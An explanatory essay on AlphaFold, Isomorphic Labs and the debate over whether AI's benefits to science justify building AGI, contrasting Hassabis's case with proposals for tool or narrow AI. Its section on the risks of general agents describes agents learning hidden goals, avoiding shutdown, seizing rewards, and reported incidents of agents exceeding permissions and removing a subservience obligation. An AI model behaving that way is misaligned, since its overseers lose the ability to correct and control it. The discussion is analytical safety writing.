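# Isomorphic Labs and AlphaFold in the argument over whether AI's benefits to science justify building AGI

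## AlphaFold, Isomorphic Labs and the 2024 chemistry Nobel

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the chemistry in living cells. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google since 2014, developed it. In 2021 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, started a second company, Isomorphic Labs, to design medicines with AlphaFold's successors. In 2024 he and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper received a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

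People who disagree about where AI should go next mostly agree that AlphaFold was worth building, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Hassabis sees AlphaFold as an early example of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do for science, and therefore a reason to build AGI carefully. Others answer that AlphaFold is nothing like AGI, and that specialised systems can produce more results of this kind without the risks of general ones.

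The disagreement depends on a few terms. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, and AlphaFold is the usual example. AGI, as Hassabis uses the term, is a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Such a system could have chosen protein folding as a problem worth solving and then solved it. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he thinks AGI is only a few years away. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without approval for each one. For example, a coding agent told to fix a program edits the files, runs the tests and tries again by itself. Tool AI stays under human control because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and superhuman ability. Of these, AlphaFold has only superhuman ability. Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI, because it also includes a chatbot that answers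 questions on any subject and then waits for the next one.

### The protein-structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. The American chemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein, let it refold, and found that it took the same shape every time. He concluded in 1961 that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape. It should therefore be possible to compute the shape from the sequence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains why this proved so hard in *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10^47 different shapes. Searching them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, yet a real protein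 folds in milliseconds.

For decades biologists had to work out the shapes of proteins by experiment, mainly by X-ray crystallography, and a single one could take years. By 2021 experiments had revealed the structure at 17% of the amino-acid positions in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

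Since 1994, researchers have measured progress in protein structure prediction through a contest called CASP. Every two years the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not yet made public, and the entrants predict their shapes. Before DeepMind entered, the best accuracy was about 40%, and a useful prediction needed about 90%. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with almost 60%. The team then got stuck, and the Academy largely credits the solution to Jumper, who had worked on protein simulations before joining DeepMind and who co-led a complete redesign with Hassabis. The team entered the new version, AlphaFold 2, in the 2020 contest. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

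### How AlphaFold 2 works

A user gives AlphaFold 2 an amino-acid sequence and gets back the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The system first searches databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences. The alignment gives clues to the protein's shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. If one carries a charge, its partner tends to carry the opposite charge, and if a water-repellent amino acid replaces one, the other tends to become water-repellent too.

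A neural network of 48 repeated blocks then works on two tables, passing information back and forth between them. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain. Geometry limits what the second table can contain, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The designers arranged the updates around triangles of amino acids so that the network would learn this constraint. A final module treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece, starts all of them at the same point, and shifts and turns them into place. The result goes back through the whole network several times to be refined.

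The confidence score estimates how closely each part of the prediction would match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains newer than anything in the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 between the score and the true accuracy. The score is far from perfect, but it helps biologists decide which parts of a structure to rely on and which to check in the laboratory.

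In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) said a problem is suitable for AI if it has an enormous space of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction clearly had the first two. Hassabis usually describes the objective as finding the shape with the least free energy. In training, the developers used a simpler objective, scoring the network on how far its predicted atoms were from their known positions.

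AlphaFold had barely enough data to train on. Hassabis gave the number of solved structures as about 150,000 in his Stanford conversation and about 170,000 in the lecture, while Jumper and colleagues counted around 100,000 distinct proteins. All the data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had filled over some 50 years. Hassabis said most people thought the field was 10 or 20 years away from having enough. To add training data, DeepMind had a trained network predict about 350,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on those together with the real structures. It also built knowledge of evolution and physics into the design.

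AlphaFold 2 does not explain why a protein prefers the shape it takes. The drug researcher Derek Lowe told The Hindu, in *Tools to design proteins, predict structure win 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024), that if the folding problem was meant to teach people molecular interactions from first principles, "we cheated." This hardly matters to most users, who need the shape, but it matters more to anyone who takes AlphaFold as evidence that machines can understand science.

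### Release, and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away. It consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics, published the code, and opened a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute. By late 2023 the database covered over 214 million sequences (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*). Two years later, Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) counted about 4.5 million users of the database's website in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the predictions would have been hugely valuable as private property. But no single organisation could have followed up more than a fraction of them, and DeepMind had itself depended on public data.

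AlphaFold 3, developed jointly by DeepMind and Isomorphic, followed in May 2024. AlphaFold 2 had dealt with proteins, while the new model also predicts how they fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested it on 428 known pairings of a protein with a small molecule. It placed the molecule correctly far more often than standard docking programs, even though those programs used information from the solved structure that AlphaFold 3 lacked.

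The same paper describes the model's limits. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts orderly structure where a protein has none, and in 4.4% of cases on that test it got the handedness of a molecule wrong. It also predicts static structures, although proteins move. One family of proteins stays open until a drug-like molecule binds to it and then closes, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form every time, with or without the molecule.

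The terms of release were also tighter. At first outsiders could use the model only through a free server for non-commercial work. DeepMind released the code to run it in November 2024, six months after the paper (Abramson, Adler and colleagues 2024, *Addendum*). By then Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a drug business that could use such a model itself.

### Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold 2 "inspired the founding" of Isomorphic Labs, according to the company's *Nobel Prize lecture* (2025). Isomorphic began as an Alphabet spinout and took its first outside money in March 2025, when Thrive Capital led a $600 million round. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reports that it raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, the two largest investments in any biotechnology company that year.

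Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the November round, and Andreessen Horowitz joined as a new investor. Isomorphic Labs (2026) names the existing backers as Thrive, MGX, GV, CapitalG, Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. GV and CapitalG are Alphabet's investment arms, and Alphabet also invested directly. Isomorphic did not disclose how much of the company Alphabet still owns. Hassabis, who cites AlphaFold as a reason to build AGI more often than anyone else, is the founder and chief executive of Isomorphic, which is trying to turn AlphaFold into medicines. He is also chief executive of Google DeepMind, an Alphabet-owned laboratory that is trying to build AGI.

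Developing a medicine takes much more than a predicted protein structure. The structure does not show whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Once researchers have chosen a target, they need a molecule that binds to it strongly, leaves other proteins alone, and survives in the body long enough to work without doing serious harm. Much of the information needed to judge all this is not in the Protein Data Bank, and some of it can come only from trials in people. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that Isomorphic is trying to put together several more breakthroughs on the level of AlphaFold. Its design engine, IsoDDE, is accordingly a collection of models, which the company combines with agents that reason about biological systems. In November 2026 Isomorphic was still preparing to take its first drug candidates into clinical trials.

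### The 2024 prize

On 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the chemistry prize of 11 million Swedish kronor in *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024). Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction".

Baker's half of the prize was for designing new proteins, work that began well before modern AI reached the field. His program Rosetta first predicted shapes from sequences. His group then ran it in reverse, drawing a shape they wanted and having the program propose a sequence that would fold into it. In 2003 they published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a structure unknown in nature, which they had made in bacteria and whose shape they had confirmed by crystallography. Rosetta relied on fragments of known structures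 and on knowledge of the energies involved, and Baker added AI of AlphaFold's kind only after the 2020 contest.

The other half of the prize recognizes that Hassabis and Jumper solved a 50-year-old problem with a system built for that one problem. The Academy named scientific uses for AlphaFold 2, such as better understanding antibiotic resistance and creating images of enzymes that can break down plastic. It mentioned pharmaceuticals and vaccines in connection with Baker's designed proteins, mostly as possibilities. It did not credit AlphaFold with any medicine, and it did not mention AGI in the announcement or the longer background paper. The committee judges finished work, so it had no reason to do so. The argument over AGI is about what to build next, which the prize cannot settle for either side.

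### What people have made of it

On the day the prize was announced, Hassabis told the Nobel Prize website in *Demis Hassabis* (2024) that AI could be the ultimate tool for scientists if people built it in the right way, and that he hoped AlphaFold was "a first example of that." He also said that such systems could not work out the right question or hypothesis, which had to come from a human scientist. In the slides for his Nobel lecture that December, he presented AlphaFold as a "proof point" for a new digital biology and called for exceptional care with a technology as transformative as AGI. On the last slide before the acknowledgements, he described AGI as the ultimate general-purpose tool for understanding the universe.

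The physics prize, announced a day before the chemistry prize, went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google the year before and had publicly warned about AI since then. He expected AI to bring large gains in health care and productivity, but told reporters that people had to worry about "the threat of these things getting out of control" (ABC News, *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*). In a call with the Nobel Prize website (*Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he said that the next few years would show whether there was a way to deal with that threat, and that governments should force the big companies to spend much more on safety research. He hoped the award would make him more credible when he said that language models really understand.

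In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (December 2024), Hinton guessed that there was an even chance of AI becoming smarter than people within about four to 19 years. He also said that AI would soon make it fairly easy to design viruses like the one that causes Covid. He did not propose in these interviews that developers build only narrow tools, but his fear of losing control was about systems more intelligent than people, and AlphaFold is not such a system.

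The American broadcaster PBS put Hinton's worry to Hassabis the day after the chemistry announcement. In Nawaz and Merchant's *Winner of Nobel Prize in chemistry*, he called his own view "more moderate" and AlphaFold "the first expression" of AI's benefits, but granted that controlling such systems was an open problem. By February 2025 he was using his new standing to warn as well, telling Axios in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Manyika (2026), a Google executive and so not an independent observer, shares the favourable reading of the prize. His *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* introduces AlphaFold as the "first proof point" of Hassabis's vision and mentions the Nobel in the next sentence.

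Hassabis himself has made some of the best arguments for the opposite reading. Less than two weeks after the announcement, he told Axios in *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) that "we don't have to wait" for AGI, because existing AI could already transform drug discovery. He went further at Stanford in May 2026, where he described AlphaFold as a specialised system that borrows many ideas from general ones. He said that if it had been up to him, researchers would have built AGI slowly, in something like the CERN physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later than it will now arrive, and would meanwhile have made more AlphaFolds and cured diseases with them.

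## Hassabis's case: AlphaFold shows that AGI is worth building with care

Hassabis wanted to build AGI long before AlphaFold existed. When he was looking for investors for DeepMind in 2010, the business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he explained that solving intelligence meant building AGI and that "everything else" meant the big questions in science and medicine. He had wanted to work on many of those questions himself, such as the nature of time, but decided that one lifetime was too short and that a general tool could help the best experts in every field at once. He now treats AlphaFold as evidence that the plan works.

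### The argument

Hassabis starts from what he calls root-node problems. He told Manyika that if all knowledge is a tree, solving these problems opens up entire new branches. Protein folding was one, and he hopes for others in fusion energy, materials, weather and mathematics. He uses AlphaFold to show what such a solution makes possible. Researchers working on neglected tropical diseases could start from a predicted structure instead of spending years determining one. Plant scientists gained even more, because structural biologists had mostly studied human proteins. He told the University of Cambridge that predicting 200 million structures was like doing "a billion years of PhD time" in one year. That figure overstates the time saved, because it assumes about five years of work per protein, which nobody would have spent on most of them.

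He also thinks the world badly needs this kind of help. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, he said he would be very worried about society if nothing as transformative as AI were coming, and compared AI to the cavalry. He doubts that countries will cooperate on climate change fast enough to matter, so he puts his hope in technology. If AI helped produce working fusion, much better batteries and superconductors, he says, energy would cost almost nothing, and people could desalinate as much seawater as they needed. In medicine, he thinks AI might cure all diseases in ten years or somewhat more.

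Isomorphic is Hassabis's attempt to deliver the medical benefits. He believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient", according to Fortune (2026). At Stanford he said that if the cost of a drug fell from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, the company could develop treatments for diseases of poor countries without needing to make money from them.

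All this depends on avoiding two dangers that Hassabis described to Perrigo. One is misuse. A system that finds cures could also find toxins, so developers have to give it to people who will use it well while keeping it from criminals and hostile states. The other is loss of control as AI systems become more autonomous and start to improve themselves. Hassabis considers both problems extremely difficult. He said experts disagree so widely about the danger from AGI itself that nobody can yet quantify it, but he thinks it is significant.

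In the same interview, answering a question about military customers, he said that the benefits of anything DeepMind does have to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". It is hard to see how AGI could pass that test while the size of the risk is unknown. His argument supports only the conclusion that AGI is worth building if people can learn to control it and keep it out of the wrong hands. He is optimistic that they can, but AlphaFold gives him little reason to be. It is evidence for what he says about root-node problems, but it has almost no bearing on whether people could control a system that decides for itself what to do.

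### What "with care" means

Hassabis's idea of care is the slower, CERN-like effort he told his Stanford audience he would have preferred. The best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI would have taken perhaps ten years longer, and in the meantime they would have turned pieces of the general work into specialised systems. He had similarly told The Guardian in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer, and researchers would have done more things like AlphaFold and maybe cured cancer (interview reprinted by Fanatical Futurist in *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster*, 2025).

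Accepting a ten-year delay is a large concession, because the delay should do great harm if the world needs AI's help now. Hassabis can accept it only because he expects specialised systems to deliver many of the benefits, including cures, while AGI is still in the laboratory. AGI would then matter most for problems that nobody has yet put into a form that a specialised system can solve. He told Manyika that the hardest part of science is asking the right question, which he still left to human scientists. That is a good reason to want AGI eventually, but a much weaker reason to hurry. He still proposed to build AGI, though, through a CERN-style project that would have worked on it throughout and produced the specialised systems along the way.

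He blames chatbots for the loss of this slower path. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, turned out to be able to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the real world or in a simulation. Hassabis calls this probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. The discovery made AI a product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and they began to race each other. The rivalry between the United States and China added a second race. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody wants a catastrophe, but a lab that takes more time over safety falls behind one that does not.

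This explanation is plausible, although it comes from one of the competitors. It explains why DeepMind did not slow down, but not fully why there are so few projects like AlphaFold, since DeepMind could have built more of them while it raced. Perhaps the race also took the researchers and computers that those projects would have needed.

Without the slower path, Hassabis wants AI to be developed carefully despite the race. He told Manyika that this means studying AI itself with the scientific method, to find out its limits and risks before deploying it. At Stanford he called for urgent government involvement, with rules that could change as fast as the technology. He also wants the first general systems to be tools, and wants society to decide later whether to build anything that might be conscious. He uses "tool" more loosely than people do when they speak of "tool AI", because he includes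 AGI itself.

In his most recent interviews, Hassabis makes the same argument but expects AGI sooner. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that he expects it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'*. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that he repeated the two-step plan and predicted that people would first feel the benefits of AI in their health. He also said that hurried legislation would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. He said that winning means bringing AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit (InternetUA, *«Це вже скоро»*, 2026).

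In November, Hassabis described more specific safeguards to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on the podcast Masters of Scale, according to a summary by 新浪网, *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). He wants labs to isolate and monitor their agents, test each other's systems for weaknesses, and let outside specialists evaluate them. He also wants people to keep the ability to correct AI and switch it off. He worries especially about AI that improves itself without human review, because it might advance faster than people can control and become an intelligence they cannot understand. By his forecast, only two or three years remain to put these safeguards in place.

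Hassabis also said at Stanford that people are right to be concerned about AI, and that companies should demonstrate its benefits instead of just talking about them. He considers AlphaFold an unequivocal good, but thinks "there should be 20 AlphaFolds" and that the industry should actually cure cancer rather than discuss hypothetical cures. This demand is fair, but it also points to a weakness in his own case, which relies heavily on a single success.

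### DeepMind's version and Amodei's

DeepMind has made a similar argument as a company. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on preventing severe harm from AGI, its researchers say they work on the risks mainly because of AGI's benefits. They believe these outweigh the risks if developers take proper precautions. Not building AGI would prevent any harm from it, they point out, but the world would miss out on higher living standards, faster science and easier access to expert knowledge. They cite an estimate that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least four to society. They argue that AGI could raise this return because many copies could work on important problems at the same time.

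The paper places the burden of proof differently from Hassabis's interviews. Hassabis told Perrigo that the benefits must clearly outweigh the harm before DeepMind does something. The researchers write that decisions to forgo the benefits of AGI "require significant evidence and careful consideration". They want a cost-benefit analysis even of safety measures that would limit those benefits. Because the risk is still unquantified, a developer following Hassabis's rule would wait, while one following the researchers' rule would carry on.

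Their scientific examples come from narrow AI. An adapted version of AlphaFold predicted which small changes in human proteins cause disease, and neural networks found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. The researchers acknowledge that the crystal search needed only current technology. They extend the case to AGI by pointing to a trend. AlphaFold already outperforms the best scientists at one task and AI systems are becoming more general, so the researchers expect superhuman ability at more and more tasks. The trend is real, but it suggests only that general systems will be able to do such work, not that the work requires them. The paper also cites AlphaFold in its discussion of biological weapons, as a sign of how capable AI has become in biology.

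Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepMind's rival Anthropic, makes a stronger claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment, and millions of copies could run at once. In biology, he imagines a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything human biologists do, including choosing experiments, having them carried out and inventing new methods. He complains that people keep thinking of AI in biology as a way to analyse data.

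Amodei thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He believes that more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for some 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. He estimates that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He does not expect it to go much faster, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others.

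This is a better argument for generality than anything in AlphaFold's history. If biology is short of people who can see what to try next, predicting structures faster will not be enough. But Amodei admits that his numbers are guesses, and AlphaFold's record cannot be used to test them. He cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle while conceding that it is "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". The virtual biologist would also need the kind of autonomy that makes people worry about losing control of AI. Anthropic has started on a modest version. Fortune (2026) reports that elite research institutes are using agents built on its model Claude to analyse and annotate data, and that Amodei's essay inspired one of the scientists behind the work.

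### Does AlphaFold support the conclusion?

One objection is that AlphaFold belongs to step two of Hassabis's plan, and DeepMind got there without finishing step one, which was to solve intelligence. AlphaFold was a specialised system, yet it could predict protein structures by 2020, so the example seems to favour building more systems of that kind.

Hassabis answers that AlphaFold grew out of research on general methods. DeepMind began with Atari games, giving its system only the pixels on the screen. The same line of work led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016 with strategies that human players had never found. Hassabis had been waiting for AI to come up with something new, and he says the AlphaFold project started as soon as the team got home. Pushmeet Kohli, whom he asked to set up DeepMind's science programme, gives a similar history in *Unlocking Scientific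 Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). Hassabis also sees a technical similarity between Go and protein folding, because both have far too many possibilities to search one by one, and in both cases a neural network learned which few were worth considering.

The history is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hassabis needs. AlphaGo was also a specialised system, and played only Go. DeepMind carried over people, confidence and experience with neural networks, but not a general intelligence that could be applied to proteins. The two systems are also only loosely similar in technique. AlphaGo searches ahead through possible moves, while AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure directly. AlphaFold does borrow from general systems, notably attention, the mechanism at the core of language models. So research on general methods can produce excellent specialised tools,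 which is a good reason to fund it, but DeepMind did not have to complete AGI to build AlphaFold.

Hassabis could make a better case for AGI from AlphaFold's limits. AlphaFold worked because people had already chosen the problem, defined success and spent 50 years collecting data. Many questions in biology lack all three advantages. A general system that could find the right question and gather the data for it might succeed where no specialised tool can, but only general systems doing science can provide evidence of this.

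### Promised cures as cover

Some critics object to how companies use such promises. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will one day solve the hardest problems, any investment seems justified, and so does any harm to other people in the meantime. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate because, he said, people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving climate change, so the world should build more data centres. Hassabis expressed the same pessimism in his remark to TIME about collective action.

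The institute adds that people who sold technical fixes in the past at least had to show how those fixes would work, whereas promoters of AGI can leave that to the AGI. It also fears that AI developers will displace people who know the subject. It cites a paper that claimed an automated laboratory had made more than 40 new materials, and two chemists who soon found systematic errors in the paper.

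Leading figures in the industry partly agree. Amodei writes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits, and Hassabis said at Stanford that the public may be detecting ulterior motives, such as raising money. His own company has commercial interests, but he often avoids talking about money in public, according to a bdnews24 (2025) article that also revealed a years-long trading effort and a project involving the asset manager BlackRock.

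The best reply is that a company's motives do not make its claims false, and that AlphaFold has already produced results. Independent organisers tested it on structures that were not in its training data, and researchers in 190 countries can use its predictions for free. Hassabis also talks openly about the dangers and asks for outside evaluation, which suggests he is not trying to avoid scrutiny. This is a good defence of AlphaFold and of his sincerity, but a weaker one of AGI, which has no comparable record. AlphaFold's success cannot excuse the costs or risks of a different technology, and a company that asks people to bear them for the sake of future cures should be willing to say which cures it expects and when. Hassabis's call for 20 AlphaFolds gives the public a number to measure progress against, but he did not set a date.

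## The opposing case: AlphaFold shows that the benefits do not need AGI

Hassabis wants 20 AlphaFolds as well as AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would build the AlphaFolds but hold off on AGI, at least until people know how to control it. The institute is a non-profit that studies the effects of powerful technologies, especially AI. Aguirre's long essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that people can have most of what they want from AI without AGI.

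### Aguirre's argument

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI because it leaves open which humans and which abilities count. He instead describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do those tasks). He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three. He argues that people are so effective because they combine these properties, so a system that also combined them could replace people, and nobody could reliably control it.

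On the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025), Aguirre gave AlphaFold as an example of high intelligence without much generality or autonomy. A self-driving car has plenty of autonomy but is not very general or intelligent, and a personal assistant can be general without being highly intelligent. He greatly admires narrow AI for science, and wants developers to start with a problem and build only the kind of system it needs, so that someone who wants help with a calendar does not have to use a system that also has expertise in nuclear physics and virology.

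He would also allow systems with two of the properties, such as a very capable general system that only answers questions, but he thinks these need much more care. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he asks for a guarantee wherever a system acts by itself. The guarantee would state how likely the system is to fail and give a reason to believe that figure, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill people. The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always switch the system off. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others have explored using such proofs, but so far the approach works only for short programs and simple properties.

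Hassabis's definition of AGI does not mention autonomy. A system that could do everything a human mind can, but waited for approval at every step, would be AGI to him and might still be a tool to Aguirre. Hassabis wants the first general systems to be tools, so the two men may be closer on what to build first than their slogans suggest. Their larger disagreement is about whether a system that capable would remain a tool.

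Aguirre says that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He would give existing nuclear physicists and medical researchers better tools instead of building a data centre full of artificial geniuses. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost", but says new medicines would be of little use if AI led to a world war or the collapse of society. He also argues that a catastrophe caused by building AGI too early could not be undone. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools cannot, people can build it later, when they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit.

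AlphaFold supports the first part of this argument, but it solved one unusually well-prepared problem, which is far from "almost everything". Aguirre seems to allow for this, because he told the podcast that general systems of moderate ability could guide the narrow ones. His proposal therefore depends on chatbots as well as on narrow tools like AlphaFold.

To enforce the limit, he wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Companies would also be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. Specialised scientific systems generally need far less computing power than the largest general models, so he expects them to stay well below the cap.

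### Other places to draw the line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, would allow much less. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article for TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He said he might make one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, or to the point where it started talking or planning. He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban at all.

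AlphaFold 2 meets Yudkowsky's conditions, since it learned from protein sequences and structures. Isomorphic's current work probably does not, because the company combines its models with agents that reason about biology. In his remark, Yudkowsky concedes that AI like AlphaFold might be safe enough to keep. He does not offer a plan for getting the benefits of AI or claim that biology tools could replace AGI.

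Karl von Wendt argues in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (von Wendt, 2023) that AI can bring great benefits without AGI. He thinks AlphaFold is worth much more to humanity than language models because it can speed up medical progress and help save millions of lives. He also argues that it is safer, because it does not need a model of the world that includes itself and so will never try to protect itself or gain power, as a general system might. In his view, many specialised systems working with each other and with people could achieve nearly anything, including new inventions.

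Von Wendt admits that such a network would be less capable than a superintelligence that shared human values, and perhaps more expensive to build. He also worries that many narrow systems could together start to behave like AGI. Unlike Aguirre, he suspects that nobody will ever be able to prove that a self-improving AGI is safe. If he is right, waiting for proof means permanently giving up AGI and its benefits.

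Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would build AI that is general but has no agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain those theories are.

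Researchers could use these probabilities to design experiments. Suppose two theories explain a disease equally well, but one predicts that blocking a certain protein will stop it and the other predicts no effect. Blocking the protein would give strong evidence about which theory is right. The system can find such an experiment by comparing the theories' predictions, so it does not need to learn by acting in the world and collecting rewards.

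The designers would try to keep the system from developing goals by training it towards a fixed objective that does not depend on its effects on the world. They could also ask it what would happen in a world where it does not exist, because a prediction about an election, for example, could otherwise influence voters and cause the predicted outcome.

Bengio's proposal is a better answer to the best argument for AGI than AlphaFold is, because AlphaFold cannot choose a scientific question, while Scientist AI is meant to suggest hypotheses and ways to test them. But the paper describes a research plan, and AlphaFold's success is only weak evidence that the plan would work. Training a system to predict protein structures is much easier than training one to explain everything and making sure it has no goals of its own. Bengio also does not rule out superintelligence. He hopes that Scientist AI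 could help people build it more safely, and could meanwhile check the actions that AI agents propose and block dangerous ones.

### The risks of general agents

All these proposals assume that general agents are much more dangerous than tools. One reason is that people cannot write down everything they care about. On the podcast, host Spencer Greenberg imagined giving an AI system access to his email and bank account, telling it to make money, and going to bed. Aguirre replied that it would almost certainly do things Greenberg had not approved of, because he had mentioned only the money. By morning it might have taken thousands of actions, too many for anyone to check.

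Clearer instructions would not remove the danger. Bengio and colleagues explain that an agent can learn a goal other than the intended one and still behave well in training and testing, so the problem shows only later. Many goals also give an agent reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire money or computers, because both help achieve those goals. An agent trained to earn rewards may earn the most by seizing control of the rewards themselves. By contrast, when AlphaFold makes a mistake, it predicts a wrong structure, which a biologist can check before acting on it.

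Aguirre thinks autonomy and control are close to opposites, because autonomy means acting without human input and control requires it. The conflict gets worse as systems get faster. A person can supervise a system that stops for approval, but not 50 copies that each work at 50 times human speed.

Two findings from 2026 make these worries more concrete. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was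 fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If METR is right, the risk is low mostly because the models' capabilities are limited, and Anthropic and its competitors are working to increase them.

The other finding comes from OpenAI, which began publishing cases of misbehaviour in September under a new disclosure policy. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that one of the first six involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". By mid-October the total had reached 19, mostly from May and June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

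These incidents show that agents sometimes go beyond what people have allowed, and that even the company running them may take months to notice. They don't show how often agents misbehave, and none of them amounts to losing control of AGI, but they are a good reason to doubt that developers could keep control of much more capable agents.

### What a ten-year delay would cost: an illustration

If AGI could cure all diseases, people would die waiting for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. So a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 7.5% of the people alive today, even if AGI would have ended all death at once and tools like AlphaFold saved nobody in the meantime.

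Building AGI now might also kill everyone. Let *r* be the risk that it does, and *s* the risk if people build AGI ten years later. The share of people alive today who survive is 1 − *r* without the delay and 0.925 × (1 − *s*) with it. The delay saves lives if *r* − *s* is greater than 0.075 × (1 − *s*), so a delay that cuts the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points always saves lives. This table uses invented risks to show how the calculation works.

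| Risk if built now | Risk if built in ten years | Survivors without delay | Survivors with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
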